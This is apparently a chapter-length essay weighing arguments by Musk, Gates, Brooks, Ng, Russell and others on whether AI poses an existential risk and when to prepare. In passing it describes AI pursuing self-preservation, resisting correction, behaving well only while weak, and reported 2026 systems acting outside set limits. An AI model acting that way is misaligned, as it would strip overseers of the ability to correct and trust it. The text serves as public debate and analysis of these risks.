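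The suspicion about Musk's signature is reasonable, because a new company can gain when the leaders pause for half a year. But it doesn't apply to the letter as a whole, because thousands of others signed it, including Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had no rival company to launch. A better criticism is that six months would have achieved little. If learning to control AI takes decades, the main benefit of the pause would have been to show that competing laboratories can stop together.

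Reports say Musk puts the odds of an AI disaster at 10% to 20%, though recent evidence for the figure is thin. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) relays a senator's account of what Musk told him. According to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026), an interviewer for The Economist asked Musk in July 2026 whether the risk that killer robots would bring down civilization was still in that range, and he did not deny it. According to that report's headline, Musk's advice is to enjoy the ride and not press the stop button.

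Two months later Musk seemed to favor slowing down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly. Musk responded "Dario is right", as Samrat X and Sharma (2026) report in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. A person can consistently oppose a halt and support a slower pace, but a company gives up nothing by agreeing in public unless it also slows its own work.

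### Gates from "manageable" to alarmed

In early 2023 Gates wrote, in an essay quoted by BroBible, that a machine might decide humans were a threat, but that this was "no more urgent today" than a few months earlier. He also opposed the proposed pause in AI development. In remarks to Reuters that appear in NTD's *Bill Gates Opposes Pausing AI Development, Reveals Different Plan*, he asked who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, and why anyone should.

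In May 2023 Gates nevertheless signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no date, probability or particular policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it.

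By July Gates was arguing that the risks were real but manageable. OODA Loop reproduces the opening of his essay, in which he raises the possibility that a future AI might want to get rid of people, then points out that people have controlled new threats before. His main example was cars. He wrote that society adopted speed limits, safety standards and licensing instead of banning them.

The comparison with cars works well for fraud or errors in medical advice. But people could learn from the failures of cars, as they could with fire in Tegmark's example, and the history of the car cannot show whether they will be able to learn from AI's failures too.

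Three years later, Gates had changed his mind about how fast AI was improving. In August 2026 he published a long essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, and gave interviews to explain it. Recent improvements had far surpassed his expectations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He said that at programming, the subject he knows best, Anthropic's Claude Code was now "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

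He told GeekWire that he used to expect loss of control to be a problem for "many years from now", but was no longer convinced. For years, he said, people in the industry had named points at which they would stop and think hard, such as when AI makes bioweapons easier to build, destroys large numbers of jobs or escapes control. In his view, the industry was now crossing all of these points at once. If so, little remains of the decades of warning he forecast in 2015.

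Gates's policy changed along with the timetable. In 2015 he did not want to slow anything down. He later wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he did not expect one. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course.

Gates also specified some of the oversight that Musk had left undefined. He wants compulsory monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, including free ones, with safeguards that a company cannot remove by copying the model elsewhere. The last condition will be hard to enforce once anyone can download a model and run it privately. He called the voluntary testing that the White House had arranged with AI companies "so empty" because it set no threshold and no consequence for crossing one.

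Much of this alarm concerns a different danger from the one in Gates's Reddit answer. In late September he said that AI was powerful enough to "drive events that cause a billion deaths", meaning that people could use it to make biological weapons. Osmonbekov reports in *'A billion deaths'* (2026) that Gates ranked this "imminent risk" above the longer-term one of AI slipping out of human control. A billion deaths, about one person in eight, would be worse than any disaster in history, but it would count as existential only if the survivors could never recover.

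Gates still holds the older fear that more powerful models "could begin to act against our interests", as he wrote in the August essay, quoted by KRDO. He is well placed to judge how fast AI has learned to program. On whether people can control it, he relies on specialists, among them Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research, so his change of mind is weaker evidence on that question.

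### Whether building AI shows that the fear is insincere

Critics say Musk would not be building AI if he really believed it might destroy humanity. Their best evidence is xAI. He started the company in the same month he asked everyone else to stop, although he was already rich and nobody made him start another AI company.

People sometimes help to create things they seriously fear because they think those things will come anyway, hope to make them safer, or are tempted by the likely benefits. Musk's work on AI therefore doesn't prove that he doesn't seriously fear it. All three reasons could apply to him. He was already calling digital superintelligence "increasingly probable" in 2014, and someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 20% still thinks a good outcome is at least 80% likely. His conduct is evidence against his believing that disaster is nearly certain, but he has not claimed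 that it is.

Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020. His opposition to a pause in 2023 suited the company, which had by then put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). The tax on AI use and the compulsory monitoring that he proposed in 2026 do not suit it, so financial interest alone is unlikely to explain the change in his opinions.

### Whether a careful developer should build first

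In May 2023, Gates gave the usual defense of building advanced AI: "You definitely want the good guys to have strong A.I." (Fortune, 2023). When asked whether he could guarantee that the good guys would get there first, he said that stopping them would guarantee that they did not.

The reasoning is that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one developer decides, that whoever does it first will have a large say in what happens next, and that it is therefore better for a careful developer to be first. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, partly supported the first claim when he observed that rivals can develop AI in secret much more easily than nuclear weapons. The difference is smaller for the largest models, since training one takes many specialized chips.

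The main objection is that each additional developer speeds up the race, and developers in a faster race spend less time on safety. As an invented example of how the two effects compete, suppose that a careful laboratory has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it comes first, and a careless one has a 20% chance. Suppose also that when a new careful laboratory enters, the chance that a careful one wins rises from 30% to 50%.

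| Situation | Chance that a careful laboratory is first | Risk if it is | Risk if a careless one is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new laboratory | 30% | 5% | 20% | 15.5% |
| New careful laboratory, same pace | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| New careful laboratory, faster race | 50% | 7% | 28% | 17.5% |

The overall risk is the average of the risks from each kind of laboratory, weighted by how often each kind wins. If the pace stays the same, the newcomer makes the world safer. With these numbers, the newcomer does more harm than good once the faster race raises both risks by about a quarter.

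Nobody knows the real values. The argument also requires the newcomer to be more careful than the laboratories it overtakes, and founders tend to believe that they are. Musk helped to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. This reasoning has now added three strong competitors to the race, which counts against it. Its defenders can answer that a careful leading company learns things about real systems that outsiders cannot, and that governments listen to it.

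Even then, building first is the best choice only if developers cannot agree to slow down together. According to one account of a closed-door Senate meeting that Musk and Gates attended in 2023, in PYMNTS's *Musk and Gates Offer Senate Dueling Visions of AI*, companies willing to adopt guardrails would still "have competitors who won't". That is an argument for rules that bind everyone. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and a colleague named Larsen proposed a deal between the major powers to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Gates would probably welcome such a deal but doesn't believe it will happen. People more hopeful about diplomacy have much less reason to accept his 2023 argument.

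### What conduct can show about the danger

People's actions are evidence of what they believe, but only indirect evidence of whether the belief is true. A doctor who smokes gives patients no reason to think that tobacco is harmless. Neither Musk's founding of xAI nor his $10 million for safety research is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Samrat X and Sharma argue that AI may still kill everyone even if the industry's leaders are trying to fool the public. Gates has conceded that his wealth and his record at Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger, but anyone can check his reasons.

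Developers' conduct bears directly on whether people can keep AI under control, because that depends partly on whether developers will stop when they see danger. Gates told GeekWire that most people he spoke to in the industry might slow down if everybody else did, and Musk kept building after his call for a pause failed. But Osmonbekov reports that in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily halted some training after their systems had acted outside the limits set for them. So worried developers will sometimes pause on their own, but they have not yet agreed to slow down together.

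## Brooks's argument that AI is a tool and not a threat

Rodney Brooks thought Musk and Gates had misread the technology when they assumed that AI might one day act against people. In November 2014, within three weeks of Musk's remark about the demon, he published an essay in which he told readers to "relax" and called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering". He had by then spent almost forty years trying to build intelligent machines. He thought AGI was possible, but so far away that worrying about it was a waste of time.

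### From recognizing cats to "centuries"

In the essay, which Robohub reprinted, Brooks accepted that a deep-learning network can tell pictures of cats from other pictures. But it does not know that a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander. It cannot explain how it reached its answer, recognize when the answer would be useful, or work out what would follow if the answer were false. It also has no goals, and getting better at sorting pictures does not give it any.

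Brooks thought the Roomba might have more intention than any other robot in the world, because it comes out on schedule and cleans by itself, while most robots repeat fixed motions or have a human operator. Yet it does not know that people or houses exist. It reacts to the sound of dirt without knowing that people have something to do with the dirt, or that its job is to clean their home. Baxter, the factory robot, knows slightly more. For instance, it will abandon a movement if the part it was carrying is no longer in its hand, but it cannot connect the person it has just bumped into with the person who trained it.

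Brooks did not expect faster computers to close this gap. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century, but Russ Tedrake and others at MIT had only recently made one land on a branch, which birds do all the time. Computers helped with the calculations, but people first had to work out the mathematics of how a wing stalls.

Researchers had also spent many years trying to write common sense down. Doug Lenat's Cyc project collected millions of logical sentences about the world, and the website Open Mind Common Sense gathered more from volunteers. Other researchers found both useful, but neither produced a system with even a simple understanding of the world. As for copying the brain, Brooks wanted to see a simulated worm that behaved like a real one before he would believe in a simulated human cortex. Brooks (2017) later noted that biologists had known the complete wiring of one worm species,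 with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, for some thirty years, but the project to simulate it was less than half finished.

Brooks then argued that to turn on people and succeed, an AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo ours, and an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them. He considered each much harder than landing on a branch, and guessed that the work would most likely take thousands of scientists and engineers centuries. With spectacular luck, he thought, AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years, and robots that used it would be useful tools, barely aware of us.

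The essay is hard to fault as a description of the systems of 2014. Its list of requirements is weaker, because Brooks asked what a malevolent machine would need, and an indifferent one might need less. The aircraft comparison has a similar problem, since a machine can lack most of an animal's abilities and still be dangerous because of the few it has. Aircraft could not land on branches for a century, but pilots were dropping bombs from them within ten years of the first powered flight.

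### Performance and competence

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, explained why he thought clever people overrate AI. They watch a machine do one thing well and credit it with everything a person who did that thing could do. He called the single achievement performance and the wider ability competence. (Hawking's "competence", which meant skill at achieving goals, is closer to what Brooks calls performance.)

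Brooks's first example was chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2015 dozens of laptop programs had higher ratings than any human had ever reached. But those programs worked by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. They had no awareness that they were playing a game, and they could not teach it because they could not explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options.

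His second example was a network that labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person would give the same label but would also know how a baby is put together. Brooks thought the network might label even a grotesque collage of baby parts as "baby". The network would also be no help to a robot that had to pick up or feed the baby. He wrote that going from such results to fear of runaway AI was like seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives were just around the corner.

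Words such as "think" and "intelligence" make the mistake easier because people pack many meanings into them. Brooks calls them "suitcase words", a term he borrowed from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Someone may use "intelligent" for a good chess program in one sentence and for a person in the next without noticing that its meaning has changed.

Brooks was right that performance does not guarantee competence, but performance without competence may still be dangerous. Rob Bensinger made this point in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. He imagined someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, steered a robotic knight that could crush people. That person would care about how well Deep Blue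 played, not whether it knew what chess was.

A defender of Brooks can answer that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov only at chess. If a system fails as soon as circumstances change, people can beat it by changing the circumstances, as Kasparov could have done by leaving the table. On this view, AI must perform well across a very wide range of situations before it can threaten humanity. The two sides disagree about whether a machine could do that without the kind of understanding Brooks has in mind.

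The history of his own field gave Brooks a reason to be cautious about predicting what machines would never do. Deep learning grew out of backpropagation, a method for adjusting a network's weights that was thirty years old by 2015. Many researchers had been sure the method had no future. "They were wrong," Brooks wrote, although he thought they could easily have been right. He also admitted that image labeling worked much better than experts would have predicted five years earlier.

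### Seven mistakes in predicting AI

By 2017 Brooks had expanded the point about performance into a list of seven common mistakes. Two of them are confusing performance with competence and using suitcase words. Another is expecting exponential growth to continue, when it usually levels off. He also argued that people underestimate how long it takes to put a new technology into wide use because they forget how slowly factories and equipment change.

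One mistake is named after Roy Amara, a futurist who observed that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example was GPS, the satellite navigation system. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely, nearly canceled the program repeatedly, and first used the satellites for that purpose in war in 1991. GPS now helps synchronize the electrical grid and decide which seeds to plant in each part of a field. Brooks thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s and were doing so again in 2017, but were probably underestimating its long-run effects. He therefore disagreed with Hawking more about when the change would come than about how large it would be.

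Brooks also accused people who fear AGI of imagining magic. If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, Newton could not guess its limits. He might expect it to turn lead into gold, and he would not know that it needed charging. Brooks argued that people who fear AGI can likewise give it any power they like, because nobody knows how to build it and so nobody can refute them. This is a fair complaint about claims of unlimited power, but if the properties of AGI are completely unknown, nobody can be confident that it would be harmless either.

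The mistake most relevant to when to act is the one Brooks named after Hollywood, whose films show a superintelligent machine arriving in an otherwise unchanged world. Brooks expected weaker machines to come first, over a long period, so that people would have adapted their technology and habits by the time a powerful one existed. This view replies directly to Tegmark's argument that people have to get human-level AI right the first time. It depends on AI improving slowly, and on earlier machines failing in ways that help people learn to control later ones.

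To support his view of growth, Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, so AI was a long way from improving itself. That comparison no longer holds. Less than nine years later, he was describing the "rapid evolution" of AI coding assistants. He still called programming a narrow field, but it is the field that matters most to an intelligence explosion.

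### Whether danger requires malice or consciousness

The philosopher John Searle went further than Brooks, arguing that a computer has no consciousness and therefore no real motives, so it could not set out to destroy anyone. Bensinger quoted him alongside Brooks because both assumed that a dangerous AI would have to intend harm.

Stuart Russell replied to Brooks and others that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions." Russell considered a decision high-quality if it scored well on the objective people gave the machine. He warned that the objective may leave out things people care about, and that a sufficiently capable machine will pursue instrumental goals such as its own survival.

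Russell put the first problem in mathematical terms. If a machine has *n* quantities to set and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose the control system of a cement works has 100 units of electricity a day to divide between making cement and cleaning waste water. If the managers tell it to make as much cement as possible, it will give all 100 units to production. The river is polluted because the managers left it out of the objective, and no malice is needed. They could require the system to spend 20 units on cleaning, but they might have left out other things too, such as noise.

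Bensinger added a real case from 2012, when faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and cost the company $440 million. The code was good at trading, but its programmers had not intended those trades.

In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, put the second problem more strongly. He was responding to a debate on the website Edge that included Brooks and began with a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, published as *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). Muehlhauser wrote that taking over the world would be a very good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. Thorstad thinks nobody has established this strong form of instrumental convergence.

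These misunderstandings were common. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) collected answers to skeptics and noted which errors each one addressed. Seven answers, including Bensinger's to Brooks, addressed timelines, and six addressed the confusion of danger with malevolence. The collection shows only where the concerned side thought the skeptics' argument had gone wrong.

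In his 2017 essay, Brooks also rejected the argument that AI could do harm without malice. The usual example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paper clips because that is its only goal. Brooks answered that no program could be clever enough to outmaneuver human society while failing to understand the trouble it was causing people. This is partly confused, because a machine could understand the trouble and still have no goal that made it stop. But Brooks also meant that engineers would never get as far as building such a machine, presumably because weaker versions would have shown the fault first. That argument is better, and it works if the fault is visible in the weaker versions and correcting it there also corrects it in the stronger ones.

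Brooks was equally doubtful about the remedy some researchers hoped for, a mathematical proof that an AI's goals matched people's. He pointed out that large teams working for years could not prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers, so they had little hope with a large AI system. He was reassured by the example of horses, which are stronger than people and have desires of their own, but which people have used for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. But people can manage horses because they are much better at planning, and a superintelligence would have that advantage over people. If his doubts about proof are correct, they also make the control assumption of the "premature" position harder to defend.

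Russell and Bensinger are right that a program can harm people without malice or consciousness, as Knight Capital's did. But people could stop that program, and the harm was far from existential. Nobody has shown that a larger, more capable program with the same fault would be beyond human control, and Brooks's engineering doubts still apply to that claim.

### What 95 failed forecasts can show

Brooks supported his call to relax with a study by Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong, the philosopher who defended a version of the orthogonality thesis. They analyzed 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. According to Brooks, they found no difference between experts' forecasts and other people's. They also found a strong tendency to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year the forecast was made. Bostrom, who cited the same study, suggested that twenty years is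 a convenient distance because it is close enough to get attention, far enough away to allow for breakthroughs, and perhaps about as long as the forecaster has left in a career.

Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". In the next paragraph he told everyone to relax, because even with spectacular luck, the next 30 years would produce only AI comparable to a lizard. Sotala found this odd. He replied that the study supported doubt about confident predictions in either direction, since human-level AI might come soon or might take a very long time.

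Brooks can fairly say that forecasters have mostly erred by predicting AI too early, which is a reason to expect it later than they usually say. But "later than twenty years" covers both forty years and four hundred. A forecast made in 1950 that AI would take four centuries could not have failed by 2014, so forecasters who named early dates were bound to look worse. And if experts forecast no better than anyone else, Brooks's decades in robotics do not make his own estimate much more reliable.

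Not knowing when human-level AI will arrive would not justify relaxing. Suppose someone is sure only that it will arrive in the next 300 years, and considers every year equally likely. They would then see a 10% chance of it arriving in the first 30 years. If they thought the danger was serious, they would want at least some work done now to prepare.

Bensinger compared Brooks to a well-informed person in 1850 who knew of many failed attempts at flight. That person could reasonably doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years, but had poor grounds for saying that flight was centuries away. Bensinger allowed that people might instead be in the position of someone in 1750. Russell answered the Edge debate with a case from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on the atom, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought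 of the nuclear chain reaction. The case shows that an expert may see no way to do something a day before someone has the idea that makes it possible, though it does not show that pessimists are usually wrong.

The case for concern did not depend on human-level AI arriving soon. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Muehlhauser and Bostrom put more weight on later years than those researchers. Muehlhauser wanted safety work to start early because he thought the preparation might take several decades.

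Bensinger made the same point with numbers. If AGI is 200 years away but safe AGI is 250 years away, the long wait is not reassuring. In the earlier subtraction, D − W is then −50, so the work is already 50 years late. Brooks could correctly reply that the 250 is as much a guess as the 200. But in 2014 he discussed only how far away AGI was and gave no estimate of how long it would take to make it safe.

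### Brooks's record as a forecaster

Brooks has since tested his own judgment. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had "held up pretty well" and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) scored seven more ahead of time, which left 19 open. The table lists some of the forecasts related to AI.

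| Forecast made in 2018 | Date given | Position in 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context | Demonstrated no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo's service looked like this eight years early, but relies on remote human help |
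| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, and really much further away |
| A robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | Correct, and no plausible demonstration so far |
| An AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
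| A robot that grasps its own and other people's existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

This is a respectable record, especially compared with those of the executives whose promises Brooks was answering. He keeps a 2017 list of twenty predictions by major executives about self-driving cars. By the start of 2026, the deadlines for eighteen had passed, and none had come true.

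However, the scoring favors pessimists. Many of the forecasts have the form "no earlier than", which can fail only if progress is unexpectedly fast, so someone who gave late dates for everything would do well in any field where progress was slow. Brooks expects to mark his forecasts about people on Mars in 2032 and 2036 as "not wrong", although he now considers both dates wildly optimistic. He does not count Waymo's taxis as driverless because a remote human can tell a stuck car what to do. That is a defensible reading of his forecast, but many passengers would say that what he expected after 2032 has already arrived.

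By his own account, Brooks's clearest miss was failing to foresee anything like the growth in SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches. The rocket had launched 46 times when he made his forecasts and 582 times eight years later.

Brooks gives himself a "no and yes" on language models. He did not know that they would be the next big thing, but he correctly forecast that it would appear no earlier than 2023 and that researchers had already published the key idea. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind these models, had come out in June 2017. Brooks says he was lucky to get the exact year right. His success is also less complete than it looks, because he had forecast something *beyond* deep learning, and language models are very large deep-learning networks. He had expected the press to be writing about the limits of deep learning by 2018, but its greatest success came later.

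Brooks's forecasting record is strongest on machines that move around in the physical world. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) agrees that nearly all the visible progress in AI has been in work that can be done inside a computer, and that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT. This supports Brooks's view that capable robot hands are still a long way off. It is weaker evidence that AI is not a threat, because an AI that can work only through computers may still be able to do great harm. None of the forecasts Brooks has scored so far tests whether people can control AI.

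### Language models that need boxing in

In March 2025 Brooks made five new forecasts for the years up to 2036. In one, he predicted that people will surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He added that nobody has yet invented those mechanisms for most uses, and that the arms races will be over developing them.

His reason is that a language model learns which word is likely to come next, not facts, so it produces something that sounds like an answer. When he asked ChatGPT how to adapt his old program to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions that used plausibly named functions that did not exist. He says that restricting a system makes it better, while more training does not necessarily do so. He attributes the recent success of coding assistants to developers building them for one narrow purpose, and expects the same approach to work elsewhere.

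Brooks is writing here about false citations and bad advice, and he still does not fear for humanity. But his assumption about control has changed since 2014, when he described AI as a tool that would do useful work and leave people alone. He now expects that a language model straight from training will not do what its makers want, and that they will have to invent ways to restrain it. The concerned side says much the same about alignment. The two sides still disagree about how capable the systems will become and whether the restraints will hold.

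### The lesson Brooks draws from steam

In the November essay *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, Brooks (2026) uses the history of steam power to consider the future of AI. Steam engines first came into wide use in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a better design let them drive factories. Further improvements led to railways, ships that could cross an ocean at a profit and, in 1884, the turbine that still generates much of the world's electricity. New uses stopped appearing around 1900. Steam cars lost to gasoline ones, and steam was unsuitable for airplanes or rockets.

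Brooks thinks that neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, may stop making progress in the same way. He grants that they are having "tremendous success after success", but says nobody knows how far they can go or when they will stop.

This position is more careful than Brooks's "centuries" of 2014 and hard to disagree with, but it is also less reassuring. Steam transformed the world for nearly two hundred years before giving way to engines that could do things steam could not. Neural networks would need only a small part of that time to become far more capable than they are. If something better replaces them, AI will become more powerful, and people will have to learn to control a technology they have had less time to study.

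Brooks wants researchers to start on the successors now, because every new technology takes decades of sustained work to become practical. Hawking gave almost the same reason for starting early on safety. In 2014 Brooks called worrying about evil AI "an immense waste of time", and he has not applied his argument about lead times to keeping AI under control.

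## Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng thought it was far too early to start work on controlling AI. In late February 2015, a month after Gates had sided with Musk, Ng told a journalist that working to stop AI from turning evil made no more sense to him than "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars."

People usually repeat only that line. In the full answer, printed in *The case against killer robots*, Ng imagined that hundreds of years from now people had colonized Mars and pollution was killing settlers. He agreed that this would be a pressing problem. But if someone asked how he could not care about those deaths, he would reply that "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He objected mainly to wasted effort and left open whether the danger would ever be real.

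### How the wording changed

Ng kept using the comparison for at least two years, but the danger he named changed. In another version from 2015, quoted in the blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), he spoke of a possible "race of killer robots in the far future" and said that intelligence was very different from sentience, the ability to feel or be conscious. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he spoke simply of "killer robots" at the 2016 conference where he joked about committees. On the question-and-answer site Quora, he wrote of "AI evil superintelligence" and added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet. By March 2017 he was telling an audience at Stanford's business school about "evil AI killer robots" (Lynch, 2017).

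Each of these words suggests a different danger. "Evil" implies malice, which the case for concern does not require. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of the interview, one commenter wrote that if AI could turn evil, the problem of making it friendly would be half solved. The commenter seems to mean that a machine can turn evil only if somebody has already managed to make it good.

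Ng told the Stanford audience that he saw no clear path to sentient AI, and he may well have been right. But "sentient" implies consciousness, and Russell was worried about machines that make very effective decisions. A machine could do that without feeling anything.

"Killer robots" is the most confusing phrase because it is also a common name for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. In 2017, 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban such weapons. Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017), in *AI's Promise and Risks*, presented Ng as less concerned, quoting a version of his remark that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out." This applied a remark about the distant future to a present problem, since autonomous weapons need neither sentience nor AGI, and the 2014 article by Hawking and his colleagues had listed them among the near-term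 dangers.

The Quora version is the fairest one to test because it comes closest to what Hawking and Russell feared. In it, Ng mentions superintelligence and says he sees no "realistic path to AI threatening humanity".

### Four claims in one remark

Taken with the explanations Ng gave, the comparison makes four claims:

1. The danger is centuries away.
2. No known path leads to it from present methods.
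3. Nobody can do useful work on it yet.
4. Worrying about it takes attention from real harms, such as job loss.

Someone can accept any of these and reject the others. For example, a person might agree that no path is visible and still think that somebody should be looking for one.

Ng gave little support for his guess that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and added "I don't know". When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, he described what current systems lacked but gave no date. His guess was far later than most. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was an even chance of human-level AI by 2040.

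Ng had a better argument that no path to human-level AI was known. By 2015, programs that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly every text available in both languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of that text. Ng inferred that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

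On Quora, Ng explained one of the obstacles. Most of deep learning's value came from supervised learning, which depended on a limited supply of labeled examples. He was excited about methods that could learn from unlabeled data, which is far more plentiful. He wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough, "but none of us can predict when there will be one."

Language models later learned from unlabeled text. Their task is to predict what comes next, so the text contains the right answer. They need far more text than any person reads, so Ng was right that they learn differently, but they still became very capable. His admission that nobody could predict a breakthrough also weakens his talk of centuries. If a breakthrough can come at any time, the lack of a visible path in 2015 is weak evidence of how long the wait will be.

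### How overpopulation differs from losing control of AI

Overpopulation builds slowly. A settlement of 1,000 people that grew by 2% a year would take about 350 years to reach a million. AI might also improve slowly, but developers can train a new system in months, and an intelligence explosion would be faster still.

Overpopulation is also easy to detect, because settlers can count the population, but control over AI is harder to measure. If Bostrom is right that an AI system may cooperate only while it has little power, its good behavior is much weaker evidence that it is safe than a low population count is that Mars has room.

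People can also correct overpopulation late. Earth could send fewer ships, and the settlers could build more housing or have fewer children. Some of them might suffer badly in the meantime, as in Ng's own scenario, but survivors would remain to fix the mistake. Unlike overcrowding, a capable AI with an instrumental goal of staying switched on might plan ways to stop people from correcting it, and if it succeeded, they might not get a second attempt.

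Losing control of AI could still be more like overpopulation than the concerned side expects. If weaker systems escape control first, in ways that people notice and can reverse, developers will have time to learn from those failures. Brooks expected something like this. But the comparison with Mars assumes that the danger will approach slowly and visibly, and it gives no reason to expect that from AI.

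### Aliens, an asteroid and a journey without air

Ten months before Ng's interview, Hawking and his three co-authors had used a comparison to argue the opposite. If a superior alien civilization sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would hardly answer "OK, call us when you get here", yet this was more or less how the world was treating AI. Russell returned to the comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, his aliens announce by email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

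This comparison assumes that the aliens are definitely coming and that everyone knows roughly when, neither of which was true of superintelligence. It also leaves out the fact that people build AI systems and can influence their abilities and aims, while aliens would arrive with both already settled. And it does not answer Ng's practical objection, because a government that received such a message would know almost nothing about the aliens and might have no idea how to prepare.

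Russell replied to Ng directly in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not say in advance how much time they needed.

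Russell also objected that Ng's comparison seems sensible only because nobody is seriously trying to move billions of people to Mars. Developers were already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to send everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe, drink or eat there.

| Comparison | What it assumes about the danger | What it assumes about preparing |
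|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation on Mars | It is far off and will build up visibly | People can act late |
| Alien message | It is certain and a few decades away | There is something useful to do now |
| Asteroid due in 2069 | It is certain and has a known date | The work could take decades |
| Moving to Mars without air | People are already working to bring it about | The need is obvious, but nobody has planned for it |

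Ng's defenders can reply that no crew would board a ship without air, so the people building it would notice the problem and want to solve it. AI companies have a similar incentive because they need products that do what customers want. This reply holds for faults that show up before release, but it is weaker if a fault appears only once a system is powerful, or if a company fears that a rival will release first.

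Russell's Mars scenario is also easier to plan for than AI. Engineers know that people need oxygen and roughly how much, but in 2015 nobody had an equally clear list of what would keep a superintelligence under control.

### Alexander's case for early work

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, tried to show in 2015 that useful work was already possible. He divided the argument for concern into five steps. First, people will eventually build human-level AI. Second, progress will then continue until AI is far above human level. Third, such AI will eventually be so powerful that human survival depends on whether its goals match ours. Fourth, research done now can make that match more likely. Fifth, this research should therefore begin now.

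Alexander was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps but only about 50% in each of the last two. Most of his readers agreed with him about the future but doubted that there was any point in working on the problem yet, which was also Ng's main objection. They compared it to computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, away from German spies.

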